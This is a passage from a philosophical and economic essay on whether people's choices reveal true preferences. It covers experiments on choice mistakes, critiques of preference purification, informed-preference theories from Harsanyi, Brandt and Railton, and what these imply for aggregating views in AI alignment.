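Another approach is to show people that their choices conflict with a principle they accept, and see what they change. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, using six standard principles of rational choice between gambles. One was transitivity, the principle that if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose A over C.

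The experiment had three stages:

1. For each principle, participants decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to make it themselves. They also saw the opposite of each rule, for example that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A.
2. They made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people tend to break the rules on them.
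3. They saw each rule they had adopted next to any choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

Real money depended on the decisions at every stage. About 85% of participants adopted any given rule, while only about 10% adopted its opposite, so they were not just agreeing with whatever they were shown. Yet adopting a rule did not help people follow it. Participants who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

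When participants saw the conflicts, they changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. One type of conflict matches a pattern that P* could not rank. Someone picks a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 when a third gamble is available, but reverses that choice when only those two are offered. If the person revises one of these choices and the analyst discards the original, P* can rank the pair.

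Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47% as mistakes because participants knew strictly more when they revised than when they first chose. That is a sensible reason, but their notion of a mistake is broader than Bernheim's. They show that people give up a choice when they see that it breaks a rule, but not that they had misunderstood the gambles. The final decision is also a meta-choice, so Bernheim and Rangel's doubts about meta-choices apply to it.

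*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) adds that the existing experiments of this type all involve some "education" or "preaching". This objection is weaker against Nielsen and Rehbeck, who presented the opposite rules in the same neutral language and found that they were unpopular. But in a shorter online experiment, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to change their choices to match the rule. The display may have cleared up a real confusion, or these people may have been more willing to defer to a rule on a screen.

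Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used a similar procedure with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The researchers then showed the students where their choices were inconsistent and let them reconsider. On average, the revised choices were more consistent with almost all the principles. The exception involved a counterfactual reference point, so the students did not simply remove every inconsistency they were shown. Benjamin and colleagues treat the revised choices as the better measure of what people want, but greater consistency alone is weak evidence for that, because a person can remove a conflict by giving up either answer, including the wiser one.

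Both experiments support showing participants their own inconsistencies. People chose to keep 37% of the conflicts, which is a strong reason to let them leave an inconsistency in place. A tool that required consistent answers would attribute to them views they don't hold.

### Why teaching people is no guarantee

Bernheim warns that assuming people choose well once they have been taught the subject would reintroduce the circularity, because a course can change behaviour through authority, social pressure or indoctrination as well as through understanding. He, Ambuehl and Lusardi devised a way to test financial education without assuming that educated choices are right.

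In one experiment, people were offered the same asset under two descriptions. For example, one might be a $10 investment that earns 6% a day, compounded daily for 15 days, and the other a promise of $24 in 15 days. These are worth the same to within a few cents, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest will expect only $19 from the investment. Suppose Norman would pay $12 for the asset when it is described as a promise of $24, but only $9 when it is described as an investment. If he also fails a test on compound interest, we have good reason to trust the $12 valuation and exclude the $9 one. His misunderstanding can then lose him at most the $3 difference, for instance if he refuses to buy the investment at a little over $9. A good course on compound interest should narrow the gap between his two valuations.

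The main course in the experiment substantially improved people's understanding of compound interest, and they reported using what they had learned. They also valued the complicated assets more highly, which is the right direction for people who tend to underestimate compounding, but overall they were no better off. Their behaviour had changed because of the course's motivational rhetoric rather than what it taught them about compounding, so valuations did not rise specifically among the people who had been too low. Suppose one investor undervalues an asset by $4 and another values it correctly. If a rousing lesson leads both to bid $4 more, the first investor now values the asset correctly, but the second overvalues it by $4.

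The result is a warning to anyone who briefs citizens before asking for their views. Even if participants score better on a quiz and their opinions shift as the organisers expected, the shift may have nothing to do with what they learned. A more demanding check is whether they now give the same answer to a plain and a technical version of the same question.

### Can a well-informed person want the wrong thing?

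Bernheim holds that behavioural economics has discredited some indirect judgments but no direct ones. Bernheim and colleagues defend this by considering the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they care too little about health. One could show that drinkers don't think about the risks, have false beliefs about them, or don't grasp how illness would affect their lives. In each case, the drinkers would be misunderstanding the consequences. If someone understands all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no remaining fact could prove them wrong.

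Bernheim takes a similar view of weakness of will. A person who gives in to temptation is still exercising their will, and calling this an error means siding with one of their judgments against another.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks this goes too far. He presumes that people are the best judges of their own good if they have adequate information and are reasonably free of bias, but he would let evidence about their welfare rebut that presumption. He argues that direct judgments are hard to find. Norma wants an apple because she wants a good snack, which she wants for the sake of a good afternoon, and eventually a good life. If only the good life is an end in itself, nearly every choice that matters to policy is about means, and deferring to direct judgments protects very little. He also argues that people can know what they like when they have it without knowing it in advance. And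 he thinks some ends make a life go badly on any reasonable view, for example if they make it painful, brutal or short, or if the person has adapted to injustice or severe deprivation.

Bernheim can accept much of this, since his own criterion covers misunderstandings of consequences, including wrong forecasts of what one will like. Sunstein suggests that people who choose terrible lives are nearly always misinformed or biased. That leaves the rare person who understands everything and wants such a life anyway. Bernheim's argument shows that nobody could prove this person mistaken by citing facts, but it doesn't show that the person's goal is good. Anyone who overrules the choice needs a view of what makes a life go well, and it would be more honest to state that view than to report the choice as an error.

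This applies with more force to opinions about humanity as a whole. Someone may fully understand that extinction would prevent all future lives and still think that the deaths of the first 80% of people are the greater part of the loss. Others can dispute that moral judgment, but it involves no misunderstanding that a tool could correct. The same is true of a wish to see others suffer. Bernheim acknowledges that one can argue against deferring to sadism, but the argument has to be a moral one, because a sadist may not be mistaken about anything factual.

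### Outcomes nobody has experienced

Norma knows what pears taste like, but nobody knows what it is like to live for five hundred years, so a proposal to make such lives possible would be hard to judge. A person might fail to understand three separate things about it: what the proposal contains, how likely its effects are, and how those effects would feel.

Participants' knowledge of the contents is easy to test. One can ask them whether the treatment would be voluntary and who would pay for it, and correct any wrong answers.

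Mistaken beliefs about likelihoods are harder to identify because there may be no objective probability to compare them with. For purely subjective probabilities, Bernheim and colleagues would check whether people's information is accurate and complete and whether they draw sound inferences from it. For example, nobody knows Norma's true chance of passing her physics test, but her past results can be used to check the information behind her estimate. Two people could pass this check even if one put the chance of some catastrophe at 5% and the other at 50%, and the criterion would give no reason to correct either.

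The definition of a mistake doesn't work for judgments about how an unprecedented life would feel, because it requires a situation in which the person understands the outcome correctly, and no such situation exists. When other people have had the experience, their reports can sometimes be used instead. Bernheim suggests that if people misjudge how they will feel about long commutes, the reported well-being of people who have them could help show what informed home-buyers would choose. For completely new situations, he proposes predicting people's choices from their physical reactions and their forecasts of how they would feel. This may predict their choices well, but we can't tell from a forecast whether the choice it predicts rests on a false idea of the experience.

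Even plentiful experience can fail to settle whether a choice is a mistake. Most people expect to be extremely unhappy if they need a colostomy, yet patients who have had one report being about as happy as everyone else. These patients are also often willing to pay large sums to reverse the operation, and Bernheim thinks it more likely that they have come to use the happiness scale differently than that healthy people forecast badly. Similarly, people born into a world of five-hundred-year lives could describe it with authority, but growing up there would also have shaped what they want, so their approval would not prove that those who object today had misunderstood it.

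## Whether true preferences lie behind inconsistent choices

Suppose a cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter on some days and fruit on others, and a customer, Joe, always takes whichever is at the front. He sees both and knows what they are, so by Bernheim's definition he makes no mistake. Some would still say that Joe really prefers one of the two and that the display sometimes leads him to take the other. *Preference purification* means reconstructing what someone like Joe would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and treating that as his true preference. This is attractive to anyone who has to combine many people's wishes, because it is meant to give a complete and consistent ranking for every participant, whereas P* leaves cake and fruit unranked.

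Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that Joe may have no true preference to reconstruct. The cafeteria example comes from Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who favour purification. In their version, the cafeteria's director has to put something at the front and wants to make customers better off "as judged by themselves".

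### A rational agent inside a psychological shell

The argument against purification runs as follows:

1. Joe's true preference is supposed to be what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.
2. It can guide the director only if it stays the same whatever the display. If it changed with the display, she would be back where she started.
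3. It has to be Joe's own judgment, since the aim is to make him better off by his own standards.
4. Joe must therefore have a capacity for reasoning that, if nothing interfered, would rank cake and fruit the same way in every context.
5. Nothing in psychology shows that people have this capacity, and perfectly sound reasoning may leave the two options unranked.
6. So there may be no true preference for the director to find.

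Infante and colleagues call the supposed capacity an *inner rational agent*. In this picture, a person is a perfect reasoner inside a psychological shell, and inattention, poor memory and weak will are faults in the shell. They object that purification works only if people behave as though they were built this way, though no economist thinks they literally are.

We can judge some choices by an outside standard, without appealing to an inner agent. If two suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake. Most choices have no such standard. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. The gap looks irrational, but we cannot tell from it whether $3.12 is too low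 or $7.12 too high.

Psychology does not identify the true preference either. Joe pays more attention to whatever is in front of him, so he gives more weight to its merits. This explains his choice on cake days and on fruit days equally well, and calling one pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. Some economists appeal to the theory that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, and identify the inner agent with the slow one. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system evolved later, as an addition to the fast one, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to form consistent preferences by itself. Their argument is a guess about evolution, but the burden of proof is on those who assume that the slow system can form such preferences.

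The more important claim is that good reasoning can leave a choice unsettled. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. To rank them, he must still decide how much health matters compared with enjoyment, and there may be no fact or calculation that settles this. He also feels drawn to whatever is at the front of the counter. If his reasons leave the choice open, he can follow that feeling without making an error in reasoning, and his choices will then vary with the display, as Joe's do.

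One could object that a rational person has to settle on a ranking and stick to it, because others can exploit someone whose choices keep shifting, for example by charging a small fee for each swap. Infante and colleagues answer that a person who never swaps anything is also safe from exploitation, although no consistent preference explains that behaviour. And if SuperReasoner did have to settle on a ranking, he might choose one arbitrarily, in which case the director would learn nothing about Joe from it.

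I find this persuasive for choices about lunch, and it should apply at least as well to questions about the far future. Someone who compares the deaths of billions with the loss of all later generations has to weigh two very different things, with much less practice than Joe has at choosing a snack.

### Savage's second thoughts

The statistician Leonard Savage left an unusually clear record of someone trying to purify his own preferences. He had proposed a set of axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, and the economist Maurice Allais presented him with two choices between gambles. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which his own axioms forbid. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

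| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either gamble, so Savage decided to ignore them. Both choices then depend on whether one would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage found that he would not, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

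Infante and colleagues point out that Savage could tell from the axioms only that his two choices conflicted, not which one to change. To decide, he considered a third choice and trusted his feelings about that one more. This was reasonable, but another person could trust a different feeling and end up with Gambles 2 and 4, which are just as consistent. Similarly, the participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment who revised their choices to fit a rule may have uncovered a preference they already had or formed a new one.

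Another way to purify preferences is to use a formula. Infante and colleagues discuss a method that the economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker devised for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor takes the patient's earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments and fits a psychological model to them, including terms for the patient's dislike of losses and uneven response to probabilities. The doctor then removes those terms and acts on the consistent preferences that remain. This treats the patient as having misjudged the probabilities, even though someone who has just read that a probability is 1% does not believe it is something else.

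Infante and colleagues would accept the method if it were described more modestly, as *regularisation*. An economist who maps unemployment has to give every job seeker one home address, even though some have two and others none, but does not claim to have discovered where these people really live. Similarly, a doctor or a computer program could tidy up someone's answers to make a decision possible, provided that nobody presents the result as what the person truly wanted. This proviso matters for collective decisions because participants might accept a simplified record of their views but object to a claim that it was more authentic than their own answers.

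### Hausman's defence

In *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to the critique, the philosopher Daniel Hausman distinguishes three complaints and questions each: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying purified preferences. He thinks we can sometimes tell what a person truly prefers without assuming an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, Hausman says, then health matters more to Joe than sweets do, and he would be better off with fruit.

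Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *'On the Econ within'* that there is no general reason to expect context-independent true preferences to exist. This is their main point, and they consider it more basic than a lack of evidence or a worry about policy. In their fuller version of Joe's story, he values health but also small pleasures, and he thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. In the cafeteria, if he had brought too little money for cake and had to eat fruit, he would have regretted that. Each regret reflects what he was attending to at the time. Asking Joe which situation brings out his true self would only add a meta-choice, which might also depend on context.

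Hausman also suggests eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options "without bias". Infante and colleagues reply that two equally neutral methods can give conflicting results. For some pairs of options, people choose one when offered both but put a higher price on the other when valuing them separately, and neither procedure is obviously the biased one.

The story of the two Joes shows that regret does not automatically reveal a true preference, but it does not rule out cases where a person's regrets consistently favor one option. Someone might regret every cake and never regret the fruit, even when hungry and standing at the counter. Hausman's inference would then be quite strong. Whether a given person is like this is an empirical question, so the critique is best read as a reason to check.

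Checking is hard, however. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that no simple algorithm leads from behaviour to preferences, partly on the grounds that many people have looked for one and failed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that even favouring simple explanations cannot exclude absurd ones, such as the hypothesis that people are trying to get the opposite of what they want. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower, which justifies giving more weight to decisions that follow longer thought. This assumption would help software interpret a hurried choice, but not the choices of SuperReasoner, who has all the time and brainpower he needs and still has no ranking.

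### Consistency without an inner agent

A defender of purification can also drop the claim that a special kind of reasoning produces true preferences. On this view, a person is rational as long as their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they arose. Joe's purified preferences are those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes are consistent and otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's.

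Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is up to him. If he still intends to take the cake, his attitudes are inconsistent. Replacing that intention with one to take the fruit removes the inconsistency, so the purified Joe prefers fruit. This conclusion does not require an inner Joe who wanted fruit all along.

This answers the charge of bad psychology but creates a new problem. Joe would be equally consistent if he chose the cake and gave up his intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change. To choose between the two changes, the defender can appeal to common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. The defender can add that this knowledge is only a tiebreaker, and that if someone with consistent attitudes still preferred cake, we should treat that as good evidence that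 cake was better for them. But the conclusion about Joe then rests on someone else's view of what is good for him. Joe's attitudes were also consistent all along if he thinks, as most people do, that one slice of cake is compatible with a healthy life.

Another objection is that Joe gains nothing when someone satisfies the preferences of an imaginary person. A defender can reply that purified preferences are only evidence of what is good for Joe. That reply is fair when the choice is about lunch, but it helps little with moral judgments about humanity's future, because there no common knowledge comparable to "health is good for you" could break the ties.

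### When the context belongs to the preference

It is also possible to keep true preferences and give up the assumption that they are the same in every context. The evaluator then has to ask why a choice varied. Three customers might all take the cake when it is at the front and the fruit when the fruit is:

- One customer never noticed whatever was at the back. The display hid an option, and correcting for that would be reasonable.
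- Another thinks that a meal out should have some spontaneity, and that taking whatever looks inviting is part of the pleasure. This preference really does depend on the context, and "correcting" it would make the person worse off.
- Another finds cake and fruit equally hard to resist and lets the display decide. There is no error to correct and no hidden ranking to respect.

This reply seems to me the most useful, because it turns a dispute about human nature into a question we can investigate case by case. But it gives up much of what made purification attractive. The evaluator needs to know each person's reasons as well as their choices, and a preference that holds only in one context cannot settle what to do in general. If someone judges after a funeral that extinction is uniquely bad, judges after a holiday that it isn't, and stands by both judgments, a government that asks for their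 view needs some reason to choose one judgment over the other.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

Bernheim abandons the idea of a hidden preference ranking altogether, because he thinks people weigh their options only when they have to choose. Many psychologists agree, saying that people *construct* preferences instead of looking them up.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues break decision-making into three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. The weighing can fail when, for example, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may understand both options perfectly well and still have no answer to how much freedom is worth how much security. Many proposals for humanity's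 future involve trade-offs of this kind.

If people construct preferences when asked, whoever asks the question helps construct them. A survey that asks about freedom first and security second may be helping to create a view rather than distorting an existing one. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that shape the preferences they observe, and denies that satisfying a preference they have induced amounts to helping the person flourish.

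Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, uses Bernheim's view to defend P*. She starts with a dilemma for purification. If true preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently must be acting against their own judgment, as if from weakness of will, which is implausible for people who choose as Savage first did. If true preferences are instead what a person would want in better circumstances, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. Thoma's example is someone who would have no further desire to read and learn if she knew all publicly available information, which has no bearing on whether she should go to the library today.

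Thoma's solution is to base welfare on people's desires for the ends they care about, not on their overall preferences. When someone's choices vary across contexts with no sign of misunderstanding, each choice is presumably an acceptable way of balancing those desires. The conflict shows that the desires are too vague to determine a ranking, and P* correctly leaves the options unranked. When a person chooses the same way in every context, the desires are probably clear enough to support a ranking. This account doesn't require an inner agent, and it explains why consistent choices deserve more weight without treating inconsistent ones as irrational.

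Like Bernheim, Thoma lets an evaluator correct people's mistaken views about means but not about ends. She admits that if we defer to people even when they are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, it is unclear why we should stop deferring when they are wrong about how to get it.

Under Thoma's alternative, each participant in a collective decision supplies an incomplete ranking, and the gaps will tend to be largest on the questions where people's values conflict most. A voting rule that needs complete rankings cannot use these rankings unless someone fills the gaps, which would bring back the false precision that Thoma wants to avoid.

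### Comparing menus instead of options

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, draws a more radical conclusion. His *opportunity criterion*, as Thoma describes it, ranks sets of options, not the options themselves. By this criterion, a person is better off whenever they gain an option without losing any. A counter with cake, fruit and soup is better for Joe than one with only cake and fruit, whatever he picks and however often he changes his mind.

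Sugden addresses his economics to citizens rather than to a planner like the cafeteria director. These citizens may know that their choices depend on context and still want their representatives to respect those choices. The criterion fits that aim well because nobody has to decide which of Joe's choices reflects his true preferences. But it also counts some doubtful changes as improvements, such as giving Bernheim and Rangel's jam shopper thirty flavours instead of one, even though the shopper then leaves without any jam.

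Sugden's criterion provides little of what a voting rule needs. It cannot rank a counter offering cake and fruit against one offering cake and soup, because neither set contains the other. It is also hard to apply when everyone must live with the same outcome. A city can offer its residents more kinds of food, but humanity cannot adopt a strict limit on advanced AI for some people and no limit for others. Sugden also has a version for groups, and the idea gives some support to decisions that keep more futures open. But the criterion cannot rank two policies that each close off a future the other leaves open.

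Thoma argues that one can accept the critique of purification without going this far. If P* does not require an inner agent, one can still compare options wherever people's choices agree. That seems right, although Sugden's criterion would still appeal to someone who objects to all correction, even of mistaken views about means.

### Norms for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, rather than try to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everybody's combined. The people the system affects should negotiate those norms. On this view, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. An assistant helping someone choose between freedom and security should give them the information they need, without pretending to know which option is better.

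They add that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. The people who rate a model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. These are judgments by a standard and need not match what the raters want. Treating such judgments as preferences can mislead. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but this does not show that they think, all things considered, that developers should build one.

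The case against combining preferences connects directly with Joe. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports giving an AI system the goal

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, U₁(x) is a number for how strongly the first person favours it, and w₁ is that person's fixed weight. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences are complete and consistent enough to yield such numbers, and that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. If Joe has no ranking of cake and fruit, no single set of numbers represents his preferences, so the sum has no term for him. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can compare the numbers between people without a further moral judgment.

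Negotiated norms suit a system that runs a deliberation. Participants could agree, for instance, that it must not present a majority's view as unanimous. But such norms do not rank outcomes, so a group that followed them perfectly would still have to decide what it wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people cannot agree, each group could sometimes run its own system, provided that this hardly affects outsiders, but few decisions about humanity's future meet that condition. They also suggest using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. Working out what those norms are is not obviously easier than working out what Joe would choose without his limitations.

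### The values behind a choice

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) aims to align AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies, markets and governments, with what people value. It proposes recording why people choose as they do, because a preference ranking looks the same whether it comes from a considered value, an addiction or social pressure. Economists can filter out the bad influences, but only by relying on ideas about good judgment that the rankings do not contain. Storing values as plain text has a different weakness, because a slogan such as "family values" can mean many things. The paper's alternative is *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value and record how values relate to and justify each other.

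Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and others developed. Participants consider how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. A language model interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", and on reflection said they would look for ways to connect the girl with trusted, more experienced mentors. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. An algorithm uses the network of these judgments to pick out the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not chosen.

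This much agreement on a divisive subject is impressive, and it suggests that people who disagree about a verdict may share more than a vote would reveal. But a fair result may still be inaccurate. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to separate what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. The same could happen in these interviews. A participant who says that the Bible forbids abortion may mean exactly that, but the interview's format favours a gentler answer. Participants also judged wisdom in response to a particular wording, so their judgments could vary with context as much as Joe's choices do.

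A list of people's values leaves out what they think should be done, so aggregating such lists loses that information. Two people can both want the girl to have the support of people she trusts and still disagree about whether she should have the abortion. They can both care about future generations and disagree about whether to ban a powerful technology, because they weigh the risks differently or expect different results. Someone has to get from the shared value to a decision, and if a model does this, the decision depends on weighing that the participants never did. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

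## What people would want if they were fully informed

Two people who care equally about future generations may disagree about a new technology because one expects it to go badly and the other expects it to go well. A tool that gathers their views could try to resolve this disagreement by working out their *informed preferences*, which are what people would want, for themselves or for others, if they had all the relevant information and reasoned soundly.

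Correcting people's mistakes isn't enough to show what they would want if they were fully informed. On Bernheim's definition, a choice is a mistake only if it conflicts with information the person had, as when Norma forgot what was in her boxes. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. If nothing she knew suggested this, she makes no mistake in Bernheim's sense, but the marriage will still disappoint her. People also fail to want things they would enjoy. For example, someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it but love it once they try it.

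### Three versions of the test

In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's *manifest preferences*, which their behavior shows, from their *true preferences*. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted to allow that people sometimes want what is bad for them, without appealing to any standard except their own preferences. He would decide what is best for society by adding up people's true preferences, excluding malicious ones on separate moral grounds.

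The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires one at a time through what he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter. Brandt called a desire rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. Suppose a man avoids all dogs because one bit him when he was four. If his aversion wears off as he keeps picturing how harmless most dogs are, it was irrational by Brandt's test.

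In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton treats a person's informed self as an adviser. He pairs an actual person, A, with A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete, vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. The test is what A+ would want A to want if he were in A's position, not what A+ wants for himself.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows both. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids, but may still want Lonnie to want them. In Railton's view, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, and Lonnie-Plus's wishes merely reflect those facts.

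The three tests give different results if we change the example slightly. Suppose Lonnie's craving never fades, however often he pictures the stomach ache. Suppose also that he has a month of travel left and could buy a handbook on travellers' illnesses.

| Test | Milk or clear liquids | The handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | With the facts and a clear head, Lonnie would choose clear liquids | An informed Lonnie would not want it, because he would already know its contents |
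| Brandt | The craving for milk is rational, because it survives | The wish to read it is irrational if it fades once he knows the contents |
| Railton | Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want clear liquids | Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want it |

Brandt's verdict on the milk doesn't mean that Lonnie should drink it. His wish to feel better also survives and may be stronger, but the craving still counts. The adviser gives the most sensible answer about the handbook. Railton points out that A+ has no use for more information but may still want A to seek it. This resolves the case of Thoma's reader, who would lose interest in the library if she knew everything. It also helps with an example in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011), in which an uneducated labourer's informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's desire for hard mathematics has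 little to do with what would make the labourer's own life go well.

The adviser is a way of working out what is good for A, so it adds little when the question is about other people. To find out whether a participant who knew the facts would judge extinction uniquely bad, a tool can use the informed self's own judgment, without also asking what that self would advise the actual self. For public questions, Harsanyi's version is the natural one, provided it covers moral judgments as well as personal wants.

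### Could anyone know all that?

All three versions assume that a suitably informed self is at least possible. Shemmer shows that to choose well, a person has to know the alternatives as well as the option itself, and be able to understand what they learn. Descriptions provide only some of this knowledge. When choosing between two films, for example, it helps to know how each would affect you, and you find that out by watching them. To choose between whole lives, the informed self must have experienced every life open to the actual self.

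Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that no one could be fully informed, and the philosopher Connie Rosati argued the same in 1995. One of Sobel's examples is the first kiss. To compare all the first kisses you might have had, you would need to experience each as someone who had never kissed anyone, which is possible only once.

Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, explains her argument about character by comparing lives with ice cream. You can try both liquorice and peach ice cream and compare them, because your tastes will be the same after eating either one. But it takes a different sort of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others than to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that they would have no settled personality with which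 to prefer either.

Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument as a choice between two imaginary observers. A serial observer lives each life in turn and remembers them all, so its memories affect how it experiences each new life. An amnesiac observer forgets each life before starting the next. This keeps earlier lives from influencing later ones, but the observer's separate verdicts may conflict, and no one remembers enough to settle the conflict.

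Gwern replies that the argument works only if the observer must never make a mistake. People judge lives imperfectly all the time, and a better-informed judge could do better without being infallible. He cites two graduate theses. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, much as we do for ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that judging a life requires taking the point of view of the person living it.

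Norlin adds that Rosati never quite proves the adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only to *full* information. They don't rule out a test based on everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. So the objection defeats the literal idea of a person who knows everything about every possible life, but not the idea of one who knows much more than they do now.

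### The order in which people learn

Even if someone could be fully informed, what they would then want might depend on the order of their experiences. A person who lived one life as a monk and then another as a soldier might end up with different preferences than if they had lived the same two lives in the opposite order. In that case, there would be two answers to what this person would want if fully informed, but the test assumes there is only one.

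Small choices have the same problem, and Sobel describes a careful ice cream tasting that would deal with it. The tasters would be equally hungry each time, clean their palates between flavours, and try the flavours in varying orders, so that a trace of toothpaste didn't spoil whichever came first. This amounts to treating the order as a frame, so P* leaves two flavours unranked if the choice between them depends on the order. Similarly, a commenter on Gwern's essay suggests that if some equally well-informed versions of a person recommend life A and others recommend life B, perhaps neither life is better.

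Three briefing documents can be read in six orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million, but each participant can read them for the first time in only one. An organiser can give different orders to different people and check whether their average opinions differ, but this won't show which of a particular participant's opinions would have been different with another order.

According to Gwern's summary, the philosopher Don Loeb raises a similar worry about time. New information can change a judgment of what is good, and later information can change it again. If we use only today's scientific knowledge, what is good for a person depends implausibly on the date, but if we keep adding information, nobody can say where the process leads.

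### Information that changes a desire without correcting it

Suppose a woman who loves swimming in the sea watches fifty close-up films of sea creatures and never wants to swim there again. The films were accurate, but she already knew that the sea is full of small animals, and nothing she saw makes swimming less safe or pleasant than she had thought. By Brandt's test, her love of swimming was irrational, but it seems more accurate to say the films spoiled it.

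Brandt's test depends on the premise that if a desire fades on exposure to facts, something was wrong with it. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, argues against this premise on the grounds that repeated vivid exposure works by conditioning, just as a childhood fright can make someone afraid of all dogs. Such exposure can show which desires are psychologically healthy, but a desire can disappear through conditioning without anyone having found a reason against it.

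Brandt tried to keep his test realistic by counting a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would *actually* diminish it. The book objects that "would actually diminish" is as hypothetical as "would conceivably diminish", so Brandt has drawn no distinction. This objection goes too far, because a claim about what would actually happen can be tested. We can check whether someone's desire fades after ten exposures, just as we can check whether sugar dissolves by putting it in water. But this doesn't establish that fading counts against the desire.

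Loeb argues that the fully informed self would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see why its wishes, even its wishes for that person, should bear on the person's good. In Rosati's version, as Norlin describes it, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, her fully informed self needs empathy that she lacks, and so will want her to stop. She may not care what this empathetic stranger wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like it. But Shemmer reports that Rosati allows the informed standpoint to have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person look for better information.

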